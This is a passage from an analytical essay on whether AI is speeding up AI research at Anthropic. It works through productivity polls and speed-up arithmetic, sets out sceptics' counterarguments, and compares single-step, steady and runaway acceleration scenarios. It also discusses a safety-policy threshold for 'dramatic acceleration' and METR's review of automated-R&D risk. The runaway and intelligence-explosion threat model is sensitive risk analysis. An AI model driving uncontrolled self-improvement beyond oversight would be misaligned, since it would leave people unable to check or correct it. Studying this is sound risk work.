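That 80% is a subjective estimate, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's staff had no consensus about it. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now try far more of them with AI's help. Both hiring and better tools could have contributed.

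The staff's own estimates of their productivity are much higher. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. They had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people voted with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

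Suppose the answers are accurate nonetheless, and that AI makes some research work 12 times as fast, leaves the rest unchanged, and doubles the overall speed. The formula for a partial speed-up, used earlier to compare Yudkowsky's guesses with Chollet's, then implies that about 45% of the original research time went on work that AI has not sped up. With the earlier sixfold speed-up of the other work, research as a whole would already have been 1.83 times as fast. Going from 6 to 12 therefore added only 9% to the overall speed, and even an infinite speed-up of that work would make research only 2.2 times as fast as it was without AI.

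That is the pattern the sceptics expect, with a large gain at first and little more afterwards. But it depends on the share of research work that AI can't do staying at 45%. If AI learned to do more kinds of work and that share fell to 20%, the same twelvefold speedup on the rest would make research 3.75 times as fast. The future of the loop therefore depends more on which tasks AI can take over than on how quickly it does the ones it already has.

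Staff told the evaluators that AI was so far speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Where the sceptics still have a case

Ramez Naam returned to the subject in September 2026, two months before METR published its study, with the essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't refute him, because it measures how fast the company was progressing, not how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

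The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas stress that each gain costs more than the last. This is a good reason to doubt that the acceleration can continue for long, especially if Anthropic has to pay for more and more AI labour to sustain it. But so far Anthropic's resources have apparently kept ahead of the costs.

Research also involves more than the well-specified tasks in Anthropic's index. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, but the result fits the survey by Chen and colleagues, which found that AI improves most easily where it can check its results. It also suggests that writing and running the code was no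 longer the hard part.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI research resembles mathematics, a field in which AI recently went from failing most research-level test problems to proving famous conjectures. If he is right, AI could become capable of open-ended AI research just as suddenly. The comparison is weakest for choosing what to study, because there is no quick way to check that choice, as there is for proofs and code.

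### A single step or the start of a runaway?

The next table compares three ways that research could make as much progress in the first 12 months as the old speed would have produced in 1.9 years. In the first, research jumps to 1.9 times the old speed at the start of the year and stays there. In the second, the speed climbs steadily. In the third, each further unit of progress multiplies the speed by the same factor. I chose the numbers so that all three give the same total for the year.

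| | Single step | Steady climb | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in months 1–6 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Progress in months 7–12 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Speed after 12 months | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Progress in months 13–18 | 0.95 | 1.63 | unlimited |

In the runaway column, progress becomes infinite less than four months after the end of the first year. Generation time rules that out in practice, so the entry means only that the model is no longer valid by then.

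We can't use the total for the year to tell which column describes Anthropic, because it is the same in every column. The speed at the end of the year is more informative. METR put it at about 2 and would not have been surprised by 3. Those figures fit the first two columns but hardly fit a speed of 4.3, which is some evidence against the most dramatic reading.

But it doesn't rule out a weaker runaway. If Anthropic made only 1.5 years' worth of progress, the lower end of the confidence interval, a runaway that started at the old speed would have reached 2.4 by October 2026. That is well within the range the evaluators consider plausible, and the equation would still go to infinity within nine months. So a lower estimate of past progress can be easier to reconcile with a runaway than a higher one.

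Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year" (Cotra, 2026). Nobody has shown that it does compound. Zvi quotes a slower projection by Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. On that trend, AI would lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, and research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

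A single step up in pace is also easy to explain. Once AI had taken over most of the programming, research would run faster for good, but the remaining human work and the wait for experiments would keep it from speeding up again. Brinsa reports that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a one-time jump in the scores followed by a return to the old rate. But the first column also describes a lasting change of pace, so this is no evidence that the pace will rise further.

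Several kinds of data could separate these possibilities:

- **More scores from the same index.** Over the next six months, a steady climb would bring about 70% more progress than a single step. The current margin of error is so wide that it might take a year to see the difference clearly.
- **A comparison between generations of AI.** A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the one before it, then measure how much each group improves the next system. If the newer model helps only a little more, the loop is weak. This would come closest to measuring the quantity that Naam's estimate depends on.
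- **The time between generations.** Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, The Indian Express reports. If each one helped to build the next, the loop is already turning quickly. If they came from separate projects that overlapped, the dates say little about generation time.
- **Records of where research time goes.** A falling share of work that AI can't speed up would point towards further acceleration. A constant share would point to a limit.

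Anthropic has or could collect most of these data, and it has practical reasons to do so. Its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, meeting it requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

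The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate, but the study's comparison period may have been a slow one, so the earlier doubt about the baseline applies here too. Better measurements may also be hard to get. METR's next post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models that anyone can use, and its full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure".
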